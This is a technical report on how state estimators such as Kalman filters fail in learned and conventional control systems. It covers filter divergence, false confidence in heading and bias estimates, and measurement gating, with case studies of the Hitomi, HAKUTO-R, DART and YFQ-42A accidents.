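# State-estimation failures as a cause of accidents in learned control systems

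## What a state estimator does and why a controller depends on it

A state estimator is software that uses imperfect sensor data to estimate where a machine is and how it is moving. Drones, cars, aircraft, spacecraft and walking robots all carry one. It sends its estimate to a controller, the software that commands the motors or control surfaces. In a learned control system, a trained neural network does part of this work, such as interpreting camera images, choosing commands, or both.

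A controller stabilises the estimated state, not the true one. If a drone is set to hold an altitude of 10 m and its estimate is 2 m too high, the controller lowers the drone until the estimate is 10 m, then holds it steadily at a true altitude of 8 m. The controller is working correctly, and better tuning would only bring the drone to the wrong altitude sooner. If the error keeps growing, the drone keeps sinking while the estimated altitude in the flight log stays close to 10 m.

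Most accidents that investigators have traced to bad state estimates involved conventional controllers, which engineers write as explicit formulas. Evidence about learned controllers comes mostly from experiments and races. But learned controllers often get their estimates from conventional estimators, so this section starts with those.

### From measurements to an estimate

The state is the set of quantities a controller needs at a given moment. *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, from a US Air Force Academy navigation course, uses nine numbers, three each for position, velocity and attitude (which way the machine is tilted and pointing). Sensors rarely measure the whole state. The lecture notes *State Estimation* mention aircraft that measure pitch but not angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), and robots that sense position but not velocity.

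An estimator fills the gaps with a motion model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the latest command. If the starting guess is wrong, the model alone generally produces a wrong trajectory. So the estimator also predicts the sensor readings, compares its predictions with the actual readings, and shifts the estimate by some fraction of the difference.

In *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, Kalman (1960) worked out how large that fraction should be. The Kalman filter weights prediction and measurement according to their assumed uncertainty. In one dimension, it carries two numbers from step to step, the estimate x̂ and its variance P (the square of a standard deviation, and the one-dimensional case of the covariance). In the model, the state is multiplied by a at each step, a command u adds b·u, and the sensor reading z is h times the state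 plus noise. The filter also uses two variances, q for whatever the motion model leaves out and r for the sensor noise. Each cycle has five steps.

1. Predict the state and its variance: x⁻ = a·x̂ + b·u, and P⁻ = a²·P + q.
2. Form the innovation, the reading minus the predicted reading: y = z − h·x⁻. Its predicted variance is S = h²·P⁻ + r.
3. Compute the gain: K = h·P⁻ / S.
4. Correct the estimate: x̂ = x⁻ + K·y.
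5. Update the covariance: P = (1 − K·h)·P⁻.

Suppose a drone's estimated altitude is 10.0 m with a variance of 0.30 m², and the controller commands a climb of 2 m/s for half a second. With a = 1 and b·u = 1.0 m, the predicted altitude is 11.0 m. Adding q = 0.10 m² raises the variance to 0.40 m². A downward range finder (h = 1, r = 0.10 m²) then reads 11.5 m, so the innovation is 0.5 m, S is 0.50 m² and the gain is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. The filter raises the estimate by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 m, to 11.4 m, and cuts the variance to 0.08 m², which reduces the standard deviation from 0.63 m to 0.28 m.

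The reading z appears in the second and fourth steps and nowhere else. P and K come entirely from a, h, q and r, which are the engineers' assumptions, and the actual error of the estimate never enters the calculation. If P⁻ had been 0.01 m² instead of 0.40, the gain would have been 0.09 and the same reading would have moved the estimate by less than 5 cm. That is the right response if the prediction really is that good. If it isn't, the estimate will take many readings to reach the truth. (Many filters also apply a gate, a test that discards a measurement whose innovation is too large compared with S.)

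When readings stop, only the prediction step runs. In this example, the variance P then grows by 0.10 m² at each step, and after ten missed readings the standard deviation is back above 1 m.

Real filters do the same with a vector of states and with matrices in place of the constants. The covariance matrix also records how errors are correlated, so a position fix can correct a tilt error that is correlated with the position error. Because most vehicles have nonlinear motion, many use an extended Kalman filter (EKF), which replaces the nonlinear equations with linear approximations at the current estimate. A poor estimate therefore makes the approximations poor too.

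### What each sensor contributes

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains gyroscopes, which measure rotation rate, and accelerometers, which measure acceleration apart from gravity. It works in darkness and smoke, delivers readings at a high rate and needs nothing outside the vehicle. Software computes position by integrating the rotation rates to get attitude, using the attitude to separate gravity from motion, and integrating the remaining acceleration twice. Sensor errors are integrated too, so a constant accelerometer error of 0.02 m/s², the value in an exercise in the USAFA course, becomes a position error of ½ × 0.02 × 60² = 36 m after one minute.

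Gyroscope errors usually cause more drift, because an error in the estimated tilt makes part of gravity look like horizontal acceleration. In *An introduction to inertial navigation*, Woodman (2007) gives the example of a 0.05-degree tilt error, which produces a false acceleration of 0.0086 m/s² and a position error of about 3.9 m after 30 seconds. (Woodman's printed figure is 7.7 m, which omits the factor of one half.) Woodman also recorded a small commercial IMU lying still, 500 times for a minute each, and computed its position from the data. The computed position drifted by 152.67 m on average, but by only 1.76 m vertically. Removing the accelerometer noise made almost no difference, so nearly all the drift came from gyroscope errors, through their effect on the attitude estimate. Newer devices of this kind are better, but their errors still grow in the same way.

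Other sensors therefore have to correct the IMU, and each has different limitations. Satellite positioning gives an absolute position that does not drift, but *Multi-IMU Sensor Fusion for Legged Robots* (2025) lists dense foliage, underground spaces and other planets among the places where robots must do without it. An IMU can bridge an interruption only for a limited time, as Inside GNSS's *Inertial Error Propagation* explains. A range finder measures the distance to the surface below directly, without integration, but that surface may be a rock or a rooftop rather than the ground. A camera allows motion to be estimated from how distinctive points shift between images, but it needs light and texture. A single camera also cannot by itself distinguish a short movement near a small object from a long one near a large object, so the IMU is used to supply the missing scale.

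In an interview with Ackerman, in *New Drone Software Handles Motor Failures Even Without GPS*, the engineer Sihao Sun of the University of Zurich described how bad state estimates can crash a quadrotor that has lost one motor. The quadrotor can stay in the air if it spins, at over 20 radians per second in Sun's tests, but the centrifugal force distorts its accelerometer readings. The estimator can correct for this while satellite positioning works. Without that signal, it integrates the false accelerations, and Sun said that feeding such estimates to the flight controller "can easily crash the drone". Sun had already solved the control problem, having flown a damaged quadrotor with position data from an external motion-capture system. The drone still needed an accurate enough onboard estimate, which Sun's group obtained by tracking visual features with a downward-facing camera.

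### Visual-inertial odometry and what it cannot observe

Visual-inertial odometry (VIO) estimates motion from cameras and an IMU with no outside position reference. The IMU carries the state estimate forward in time, and the points tracked by the camera limit its drift (*Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight*, 2026). VIO still calculates position by adding up movements, and Huang (2019) warns in *Visual-Inertial Navigation*, a review of the field, that the error may grow without bound unless satellite positioning, an existing map or the recognition of a previously visited place constrains the estimate.

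Better sensors would slow the drift but could not remove it, because some of the quantities are unobservable, meaning that no sequence of the available measurements determines them. For example, a robot at position p on a line that measures its distance to a landmark at f gets the reading f − p. Adding 100 m to both p and f leaves every reading unchanged, so the robot can learn its position relative to the landmark but not the absolute position of either.

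VIO has four such blind directions, according to *Observability and Consistency Analysis for Visual-Inertial Navigation with Anchored Feature Parameterizations* (Cohen, Korotkine and Forbes, 2026). Three are the coordinates of global position. The fourth is yaw, or rotation about the vertical, so VIO cannot tell which way is north. *Geometric Symmetry Reduction of the Unobservable Subspace for Kalman Filtering* (2019) gives the physical reason. Cameras and IMUs take only local measurements, so they cannot detect a shift or turn that moves the vehicle and all its surroundings together. The exception is a tilt relative to gravity, which the IMU can detect, so roll and pitch are observable. *Observability Analysis of Aided INS with Heterogeneous Features* (2018) counts velocity and the IMU's biases as observable too.

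This split is fairly convenient for control. A drone needs tilt and velocity to stay in the air, and VIO can supply both. VIO is less suited to flying to a fixed point on a map, because nothing in it stops the position and yaw estimates from drifting slowly away from the map. VIO data alone should never shrink a filter's covariance in these four directions (three for position and one for yaw). But Cohen and colleagues note that standard EKF versions produce overconfident estimates because of their linear approximations.

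All of this requires the camera to have something to track. In front of a blank wall, a VIO system falls back on the IMU, with the error growth that Woodman measured. *Not Losing Your Way* (D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that makes its own landmarks by dropping pebbles or dabbing marks on walls with a sponge. In corridor tests, with five runs per configuration, the complete system cut the typical position error by about 35 per cent compared with plain VIO. The drone flew those tests using position data from external motion capture, so the figure measures the quality of the estimate, not how well the drone would have flown using it.

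### Designing estimator and controller apart

Engineers usually design the estimator and the controller separately, and for one class of systems theory allows it. Take a linear machine ẋ = Ax + Bu with measurements Cx, where the dot marks a rate of change. The controller computes its command from the estimate, u = −Lx̂, and the estimator corrects itself with gain K. Call the estimation error e = x − x̂. As the *State Estimation* notes derive (with the letters K and L the other way round), the whole system then obeys two equations:

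ẋ = (A − BL)x + BLe

ė = (A − KC)e

The first equation generalizes the example of the drone at the wrong altitude. The estimation error acts on the machine through BL, just as a command would. The second contains no x, so the error dies away at a pace set by K alone, whatever the machine is doing. So if the controller would be stable with the true state, and the estimator's error dies away, the combination is stable. This is the separation principle. A stronger version holds with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost (a penalty on squared deviations and squared commands). In that case, the best Kalman filter and the best controller for a known state, designed separately, together form the best possible controller, which engineers call the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator.

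In practice, designers make the estimator faster than the controller so that estimation errors decay before they have much effect on control. How much faster is a matter of judgement. *State Estimation* recommends three to ten times as fast, while lecture slides from LTH (2017), the engineering faculty at Lund University, give a factor of two. The slides also qualify the separation result with a warning about disturbances and modelling errors.

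The warning matters because the second equation depends on a cancellation. The machine's response to the command drops out only if the estimator's model contains exactly the same response. Suppose the motors deliver m times the force that the model assumes. The error equation becomes

ė = (A − KC)e + (m − 1)Bu

and since u depends on the estimate, the motion of the machine now feeds the error while the error feeds the motion. Each half can be stable on its own and the loop can still blow up.

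Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked how much mismatch such a loop is sure to survive. The complete abstract reads "There are none." This came as a surprise, because the same regulator with access to the true state has generous margins: it stays stable if the actuators lose up to half their strength, or if they gain any amount. Doyle's counterexample is a small one, with two states, one command and one measurement. Two design numbers set the gains, f for the controller and d for the filter, and in this problem both are always greater than 4. The loop can be stable only if

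1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0

which means m < 1 + 1/(d·f). Since d·f exceeds 16, a motor 6.25 per cent stronger than the filter's model assumes makes the loop unstable, however the designer tunes it. A more aggressive controller, or a filter designed for larger disturbances of the kind in the example, raises d·f and shrinks the margin towards zero.

Many LQG loops work well, but Doyle's counterexample shows that optimality does not guarantee a safety margin, so each design needs its own test. As a partial remedy, Doyle suggested designing the filter as if certain extra noises were present, which sacrifices some accuracy for robustness. The separation principle does not generally hold for nonlinear systems, even when the model is perfect. A neural network policy is nonlinear, so the principle's guarantee does not carry over to it, even with a good estimator.

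### Four arrangements and three kinds of fault

The consequences of a wrong estimate depend on where the learned components are in this loop. Four arrangements cover nearly all the systems relevant to this report.

1. A conventional estimator with a conventional controller. The drone of D'Angelo and colleagues has this design, with an EKF-based VIO system and a standard autopilot. After a failure, investigators can read the estimate, the covariance and the innovations from the log, provided that the vehicle recorded them.
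2. Learned perception with a conventional controller. A network turns images or other raw data into a measurement, such as the position of an obstacle, or into part of the state. *Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry* (2026) covers one variety, in which networks estimate velocity and displacement from IMU data, for instance as a short-term fallback when vision fails. A filter downstream needs a value of r for such a measurement, and a network's errors may be nothing like the steady random noise that r describes.
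3. A conventional or hybrid estimator with a learned policy, where hybrid means a conventional filter that takes in the output of a network. The estimate is still there to inspect. How the policy responds to a wrong one depends on its training, and the surest way to learn that is to try it. A related case is the drone in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025), which navigates by deep learning but gets its own motion from VINS-Fusion, a conventional VIO system.
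4. Pixels to commands, with no explicit estimate. One network maps camera images directly to motor or steering commands. Whatever it computes about position and speed is spread through its internal activations, so there is no covariance to check and no innovation to monitor.

Accident accounts often conflate three kinds of fault that are useful to distinguish. In a sensor fault, the device itself delivers wrong data or none, as when the range finder reads 11.5 m but the ground is 9 m below. In an estimation failure, the estimate is wrong by enough to matter, whatever the cause. In a control fault, the estimate is good but the command is bad.

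A sensor fault does not always cause an estimation failure, because the filter may discard or outweigh the bad reading. Estimation can also fail when every sensor is working, such as when a camera points at a blank wall and there are no visual features to track.

Doubtful cases can be tested by imagining that the controller had received the true state instead of the estimate, with nothing else changed. If the machine would then have behaved properly, the failure was one of estimation. Doyle's unstable loop is an estimation failure by this standard, although its sensor works and its control law is optimal. One number in the filter's model was wrong, and the same control law would have tolerated the stronger motor if it had been given the true state.

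## How a filter becomes confident and wrong

A Kalman filter computes its gain without using the actual error, so its estimate can get worse while its covariance shrinks. Engineers call this divergence. In *Optimal Filtering*, Anderson and Moore (1979) use the term when the computed covariance stays bounded but the true error becomes very large relative to it or grows without limit. They attribute divergence more often to modeling errors than to arithmetic errors.

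### A descent missing from the model

Suppose a drone carries a downward range finder and a filter that assumes a constant altitude. In the notation of the previous section, a = 1, there is no command term, q = 0 and r = 1 m². The filter starts with no knowledge of the altitude, so its initial variance is infinite. In fact, the drone is descending from 100 m at 1 m/s, and the range finder measures its altitude once a second without error.

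1. The first reading is 100 m. With an infinite prior variance the gain is 1, so the estimate becomes 100 m, with a variance of 1 m².
2. The second reading is 99 m. The model predicted 100 m, so the innovation is −1 m. The gain has fallen to 1/2, the estimate moves to 99.5 m and the variance drops to 0.5 m².
3. The third reading is 98 m and the innovation is −1.5 m. The gain is now 1/3, which brings the estimate to 99 m.

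After n readings the gain is 1/n, the variance is 1/n m², and the estimate is the average of all the readings. At the 100th reading the drone is 1 m above the ground. The innovation is −50 m, but the gain is 0.01, so the estimate moves by only half a metre, to 50.5 m. The estimate is 49.5 m too high, yet the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.1 m.

The innovation grows as fast as the gain shrinks, so each reading lowers the estimate by half a metre while the drone falls a full metre. A controller set to level off at 10 m would fly this drone into the ground with the estimate still at 50 m. Even if the drone hovered at 1 m, the filter would need another 4,850 readings, or about 81 minutes, to reduce its error to 1 m. A gate set at three standard deviations would increase the error by discarding every reading from the seventh on.

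Anderson and Moore use nearly the same example, and a second in which the true state takes random steps instead of drifting steadily. If those steps had a standard deviation of 1 m each second, the typical error after 100 readings would be 5.7 m, while the filter would again report 0.1 m. They write that old data "saturate" such a filter, and that it may have "learned the wrong state". They associate divergence with little or no process noise (the q in the filter), bias errors, and a model that does not settle back after a disturbance. A model of vehicle position always meets the last condition, because a drone pushed sideways by a gust does not drift back by itself.

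### What process noise cures and what it costs

Adding process noise stops the gain from falling to zero. Each prediction step now raises the variance by q, and the gain settles where this increase balances the reduction from the next reading. For the altitude filter, the variance before each reading settles at

P⁻ = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

and the gain at K = P⁻/(P⁻ + r). While the drone descends by 1 m per reading, the estimate trails it by (1 − K)/K metres. The table gives the results after 100 readings. Its last column is for a different flight, in which the drone really does hover and the range finder has the random noise that the filter assumes.

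| Process noise q (m² per step) | Gain | Error during the descent | Reported standard deviation | Typical error in a true hover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 49.5 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.5 m | 0.31 m | 0.22 m |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 m | 0.71 m | 0.58 m |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.2 m | 0.91 m | 0.84 m |

With q = 0.5 the filter follows the descent fairly well, but in a hover its estimate is nearly six times as noisy as it is without process noise (last column). More readings will not reduce this noise, and the controller will respond to it with needless corrections.

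A filter with a little process noise can also be badly overconfident. With q = 0.01 the error no longer grows, but it is 31 times the reported standard deviation. Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, demonstrated both "true" and "apparent" divergence in a system with a single variable. True divergence usually means that the error grows without limit, as in the first row of the table. Apparent divergence usually means that the error levels off far above what the covariance implies, as in the second row.

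Anderson and Moore show that if the assumed values of q, r and the initial variance are all at least as large as the real ones, and the rest of the model is right, the reported covariance is an upper bound on the actual one. An engineer who knows only the worst-case noise can therefore design for that. But a steady descent isn't noise, so this guarantee doesn't cover it, and even with q = 0.5 the error exceeds the reported standard deviation. Fitzgerald likewise found that raising the process noise may or may not correct a divergence. Raising it also shifts weight from the model to the sensors, which doesn't help if a sensor is wrong.

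Discounting past readings exponentially also keeps old data from dominating, and Anderson and Moore show that it is equivalent to adding process noise. For example, halving the weight of old readings every second gives the altitude filter a gain of 0.5 and the same 1 m lag as in the table. Engineers can also use only a fixed window of recent readings, or set a minimum gain, which Anderson and Moore consider somewhat crude. Another method is to adjust q in flight according to the innovations, whose statistics are also the main evidence that a filter is diverging.

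The most direct fix is to add the missing quantity to the model. A filter that estimates vertical speed as well as altitude can follow a steady descent without lag. Its estimates will still be wrong when the speed changes, so it needs process noise on the speed instead.

### False certainty about heading

A filter is inconsistent when its actual errors are larger than its covariance implies. The linear approximations in an EKF can make it inconsistent even when the motion model and noise values are right. These approximations cause the overconfidence that Cohen and colleagues noted in VIO, which cannot observe global position or yaw. The inverse of the covariance measures how much information the filter has. *Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM* (2019) argues that it should therefore show no gain in those directions, but in a standard EKF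 it shows a gain in yaw.

A small example makes the mechanism visible. A camera stays in one place and measures the direction of a landmark relative to the way the camera is pointing. Turning the camera and the landmark together about the camera's position would leave the reading unchanged, so no number of readings can reveal the true heading. In the linear approximation, each reading depends on

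s/d − δ

where s is the error in the landmark's sideways position, d its estimated distance and δ the heading error in radians. As long as d stays at 20 m, every reading supplies the same equation, and one equation cannot fix two unknowns. Now suppose that a range measurement changes the estimated distance to 21 m. The next reading supplies s/21 − δ, which is a second, different equation. Together the two have a unique solution for s and δ, and the covariance of the heading shrinks although no sensor has measured the heading.

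Position does not have this problem. *T-ESKF* (2025) points out that only the unobservable directions that depend on the state can disappear in this way. The effect of a turn depends on where the landmarks are, so it changes whenever their estimated positions change, whereas a sideways shift moves everything by the same amount, whatever the estimate. *Unobservable Subspace Evolution and Alignment for Consistent Visual-Inertial Navigation* (2025) recounts that researchers found an early clue to the cause when they linearised at the true state and the inconsistency vanished. A vehicle in service cannot do this because the true state is unknown.

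*An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015), which concerns robots that map their surroundings while locating themselves on the map, quotes earlier work that called the unjustified reduction in covariance "a primary cause of filter inconsistency". *State Estimation for Human Motion and Humanoid Locomotion* (2022) warns that the false information can eventually make the filter diverge, and that optimisation-based estimators have the same weakness if they rely on linearised models. When a vehicle receives a real heading reference, the filter gives it little weight because the covariance is already small. A remaining heading error of 2 degrees puts the vehicle 35 m off course after a kilometre.

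*PIEKF-VIWO* (2023) lists several remedies. The first-estimates Jacobian method keeps linearising at the first estimate, which is 20 m in the example. The two equations then stay identical, but the approximation is poor if the landmark turns out to be 30 m away. Other filters impose the correct blind directions as a constraint, or express everything relative to the robot instead of a fixed map. Invariant filters define the error so that the blind directions no longer depend on the estimate. These methods only stop the covariance from shrinking without cause, and none of them measures yaw.

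### Errors that end up in a bias estimate

Many filters estimate the biases of their own sensors. No instrument measures a gyroscope's bias directly, so the filter infers it from the innovations. If the attitude computed from the gyroscope keeps running ahead of the attitude from a camera or star tracker, the filter assigns part of the difference to gyroscope bias. It does this even when the difference comes from something else, such as a disturbance in the star tracker.

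Suppose the gyroscope is perfect, but a temporary error in the reference produces a mismatch of 0.05 degrees over ten seconds. If the filter attributes all of it to the gyroscope, the bias estimate becomes 0.005 degrees per second, or 18 degrees per hour. Good reference data would soon correct this. But if the reference drops out first, the filter keeps subtracting this false bias, and the error in its attitude estimate grows steadily.

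### The loss of Hitomi

The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi broke up in orbit on 26 March 2016, 38 days after launch. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts the satellite's cost at $273 million. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from an investigation by the Japanese space agency JAXA, traces the breakup to a false gyroscope bias.

Hitomi's filter and controller were both conventional. A star tracker, a camera that finds attitude from the positions of stars, corrected the attitude computed from the gyroscopes. The filter also estimated the gyroscopes' bias so that the satellite could hold its attitude when the Earth blocked the star tracker's view.

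In the early hours of 26 March, Japan time, Hitomi turned from the Crab Nebula towards an active galaxy. The star tracker began tracking again at about 04:10, once the Earth no longer blocked its view, and the filter restarted. The designers had chosen a high gain for restarts so that the attitude estimate would settle quickly, leaving more time for observing. The high gain also made the bias estimate jump. After earlier restarts, continuous star-tracker data had soon brought it back down, but this time the tracker lost its lock within about four minutes. JAXA thinks too few bright stars met the tracker's default settings, which engineers had planned to tune after that date. The bias estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour, while the real bias was about 0.3.

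By about 04:14 the star tracker was working again and measuring the true attitude, but the software rejected its data because of a rule that discarded any star-tracker attitude more than 1 degree from the estimate. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the error in the estimate passed 1 degree in less than three minutes and kept growing, so the software kept rejecting the correct measurements. The designers had introduced the rule because the tracker was occasionally noisy and the gyroscopes were normally accurate, and they expected ground staff to deal with exceptions. A second star tracker was on board, but the team had not finished adjusting the trackers and was using only one.

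Subtracting the false bias from the gyroscope readings made a motionless satellite appear to rotate. The controller tried to stop this apparent rotation with the reaction wheels, which are flywheels that turn the satellite one way as they speed up the other way. This made the satellite actually rotate at about 22 degrees per hour, while its estimated attitude stayed on target.

The turn slowly took the solar panels away from the Sun. Hitomi had a sun sensor that could have exposed the error, but the automatic check for a wrong Sun angle did not use it. The sensor's accurate field of view covered 20 degrees, while normal observations allowed the Sun to be up to 30 degrees off, and the project wanted to avoid needless switches to safe mode. The check instead calculated the Sun angle from the estimated attitude, which was wrong. The designers had also considered an automatic alarm for missing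 star-tracker updates, but they left that job to ground staff, and the procedure for it was not properly passed on. Telemetry at 05:49 showed low power and odd temperatures, but nobody then assessed the attitude.

Meanwhile, angular momentum was building up in the reaction wheels. Magnetic coils normally remove it by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but the wrong attitude estimate kept them from working properly. At the last contact, which ended at 10:04, the wheels held 112 of the permitted 120 newton-metre-seconds, and the Sun was about 123 degrees from where it should have been.

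A few minutes later, by JAXA's estimate, the wheels reached their limit and the satellite switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters. This mode could have rescued the satellite because it used a backup computer and backup gyroscopes and searched for the Sun with the sun sensor, so it did not need the old estimate. But the thruster settings were wrong. Operators had sent new ones on 28 February, after the satellite extended a long instrument boom that changed its mass distribution. An operator doing this job for the first time did not know that negative numbers from one software tool had to be converted to positive ones before being entered into another. The tools had no manual, a simulator test was requested verbally without a clear explanation of its purpose, and JAXA did not check that anyone had verified the result.

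In JAXA's simplified example of the faulty settings, a command for negative torque fires thrusters that push in the positive direction. Each attempt to slow a positive rotation therefore sped it up. Within about half an hour the rotation was fast enough to tear off the solar panels and the boom. According to structural analysis, the panel mounts break at about 150 degrees per second, more than 20,000 times the speed of the original turn.

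The evidence is stronger for the first half of this account than for the second. Telemetry recorded the false bias, the continued rejection of star-tracker data and the momentum in the wheels. The thruster phase happened while the spacecraft was out of contact, so the evidence for it comes from simulations and the debris that telescopes later tracked. In JAXA's reconstruction, the loss required both errors. The first was an estimation failure, because the controller would have kept Hitomi pointing at its target if it had used the true attitude. The thruster settings were a separate control fault that would have stayed harmless until something else triggered the safe mode.

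The designers had expected the jump in the bias estimate. Members of the review meetings before launch discussed it and decided, though not unanimously, against readjusting the filter. JAXA's lessons include that software should not keep rejecting a star tracker for long periods, and that the check for a wrong attitude should use independent measurements, such as sun sensor readings or the power from the solar panels.

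### The YFQ-42A crash

The YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) gives the cause as "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". This seems to mean that the autopilot was using wrong values for both.

The company's president, David Alexander, told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the autopilot was a new design for hard manoeuvres and had made only about 43 flights. It uses nonlinear inversion, a conventional method that calculates, from a model of the aircraft, the control movements that should produce the desired motion. If the model has the wrong weight or centre of gravity, those movements will be wrong even when the estimates of speed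 and attitude are exact. It is unclear from the published cause whether the software estimated weight and centre of gravity in flight or calculated them from stored data, so a diverging filter may have had no part in the crash. The closer parallel is Doyle's unstable loop, which had the wrong figure for motor strength.

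## Good measurements rejected and false ones accepted

The rule that made Hitomi's software discard correct star-tracker data is called a gate. Many estimators have one because sensors sometimes produce absurd readings. Dust can reflect a range finder's laser, and a satellite receiver can pick up a signal that has bounced off a building. Without a gate, one such reading can pull the estimate far from the truth. But when a measurement differs too much from the estimate, a gate always rejects the measurement, even if the estimate is wrong. All the accidents in this section involved conventional estimators and controllers.

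### The threshold

A gate uses two numbers that the filter already computes, the innovation y and its predicted variance S. It rejects the measurement when

y² / S > γ

where γ is a threshold that the engineer chooses. With γ = 9, the gate rejects any reading more than three standard deviations from the prediction, so engineers call it a three-sigma gate. (For several measurements at once the ratio becomes yᵀS⁻¹y, and the engineer takes γ from a chi-squared distribution.)

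For the climbing drone in the first section, the predicted reading was 11.0 m and S was 0.50 m². A three-sigma gate accepts anything within 2.1 m of the prediction. If the filter's assumptions are right and the noise is Gaussian, the gate discards about one good reading in 370. But it accepts a faulty reading of 13 m, which raises the estimate by 1.6 m at a gain of 0.8.

Tightening the gate to two sigma limits the error any one faulty reading can cause to 1.1 m, but the gate discards one good reading in 22. A five-sigma gate discards almost no good readings but accepts errors of up to 3.5 m.

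That trade-off is manageable as long as S is realistic. The problem is worse when the filter is overconfident, because S is then too small and the gate starts to reject correct readings for being far from a wrong estimate.

The constant-altitude filter from the previous section shows how this happens. With a three-sigma gate, it accepts the first six readings from the descending drone. The sixth is 95 m against a prediction of 98 m, which gives a ratio y²/S of 7.5. The seventh is 94 m against a prediction of 97.5 m, which raises the ratio to 10.5, so the gate rejects it.

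The estimate therefore stays at 97.5 m. S also stays the same, because this filter has no process noise, while the drone sinks another metre every second. The range finder's readings are all exact, but their ratios grow from 17 at the eighth reading to nearly 8,000 at the hundredth. By then the drone is 1 m above the ground and the error is 96.5 m, about twice what it was without a gate.

A looser threshold barely helps. The ratio at the kth reading is k(k − 1)/4 if the gate has accepted every earlier reading, so a five-sigma gate (γ = 25) starts rejecting readings at the eleventh instead of the seventh.

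Process noise helps more, because the variance grows while the gate is shut and the gate widens with it. Suppose the true altitude jumps by 10 m and then stays constant. With q = 0.5 m², the altitude filter starts accepting readings again at the twentieth attempt. With q = 0.01 m², it needs about 1,000 attempts, or 17 minutes at one reading a second. If the gap between the readings and the estimate keeps growing steadily, as it does in a descent, the filter may never accept a reading again, because the gap grows in proportion to time and the gate's width grows only roughly with its square root.

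### A crater rim that looked like a broken sensor

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, HAKUTO-R Mission 1, in April 2023 because a gate rejected correct altitude measurements. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the lander began its descent from about 100 km and completed its planned braking after roughly an hour, slowing to less than 1 m/s in an upright position. At that point, it estimated its altitude as zero while it was still about 5 km above the surface.

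The lander calculated its altitude from an IMU and also measured it with a laser range finder. The two altitudes had converged during the descent, SpaceNews reported from the company's briefing. The calculated altitude changes only when the lander moves up or down, but the measured altitude also changes with the height of the ground below. As the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, the ground below dropped by about 3 km, and the measured altitude rose sharply by the same amount.

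The reading was correct, but it differed from the software's estimate by more than the designers had allowed for, so the software classified the range finder as faulty and discarded its data from then on. The lander continued down on its thrusters at about 1 m/s until it ran out of propellant, still kilometres above the surface, and fell. SpaceNews gives an impact speed of more than 100 m/s, which in lunar gravity requires a fall of at least 3 km.

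The range finder data rose by 3 km and the final error was 5 km, and ispace does not explain the difference. The ground may have continued to fall away beyond the rim, or the inertial estimate may have drifted once nothing was correcting it.

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said at the briefing that the company had deliberately included the gate to protect the lander against a failure of the sensor hardware. The rule was sensible for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a basaltic plain with few craters, where a sudden jump of 3 km would almost certainly have meant a broken instrument. But after the mission passed its critical design review in February 2021, ispace moved the landing to Atlas Crater, hoping to make the mission more valuable to itself and its customers. The company ran many landing simulations after the move but concluded that they had not adequately represented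 the terrain along the approach.

In the formula, S did not account for the terrain. The engineers could have given the software a terrain map so that it could predict the jump, or widened the gate while the lander crossed the rim. They could also have programmed the software to resume using the range finder once its readings fell smoothly at the lander's own rate of descent, since a failed laser is unlikely to produce such readings. ispace did not mention any rule for reinstating the sensor in its account.

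This is about as clean an estimation failure as the record contains. The sensor worked, and Ujiie said that the guidance and control systems worked properly too. The software came from the American laboratory Draper, but ispace accepted responsibility because it had set the requirements. (The company's second lander crashed in 2025 after a different problem with range data, which belongs to the next section.)

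### Restarting from a biased measurement

Software can also reset an estimator when the gap between its estimate and the sensor measurement exceeds a limit, discarding the estimate and restarting from the measurement. This would have saved HAKUTO-R, and probably Hitomi. But the reset doesn't check the measurement, so it works only if the measurement is accurate enough.

NASA's DART spacecraft (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) went into orbit on 15 April 2005 to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground, and it could not receive commands. Less than 11 hours into its 24-hour mission, it collided with the satellite. NASA withheld the full investigation report because of export controls, but its *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes the failure in some detail.

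DART's software restarted its position and velocity estimates from the primary GPS receiver whenever the estimates differed too much from the measurements. The receiver's velocity was consistently wrong by about 0.6 m/s, so each restart gave the new estimate a false velocity. The estimate then drifted away from the measured position, and about three minutes later the software restarted it again. An error of 0.6 m/s adds up to 108 m in three minutes if nothing corrects it. The cycle continued throughout the mission.

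DART was still measuring its position between restarts, and those measurements should have corrected the error. How well they could do so depended on the filter's gain, K. In a simple filter with a constant velocity error of v metres per reading, the innovation levels off at v/K. Halving the gain therefore doubles the innovation, and a low enough gain pushes it past any fixed limit. DART's filter was more complicated, but the investigation board found the same dependence. The restarts would have ended with the gain that the engineers originally chose. They lowered it shortly before launch, and because of schedule pressure nobody tested the new value on the flight hardware and software.

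Engineers made that change after fixing a missing unit conversion in a simulation, because simulated performance near the satellite then looked better with a lower gain. But the simulation also assumed that the receiver measured velocity perfectly. A late change to the restart logic had made the software use the receiver's velocity for the first time, and most of the team did not know about it. The people who tested the receiver thought that nothing used its velocity output, so they neither fixed the bias nor added it to the simulation. The design was meant to tolerate velocity errors of up to 2 m/s, but in flight it could not tolerate an error less than a third that size.

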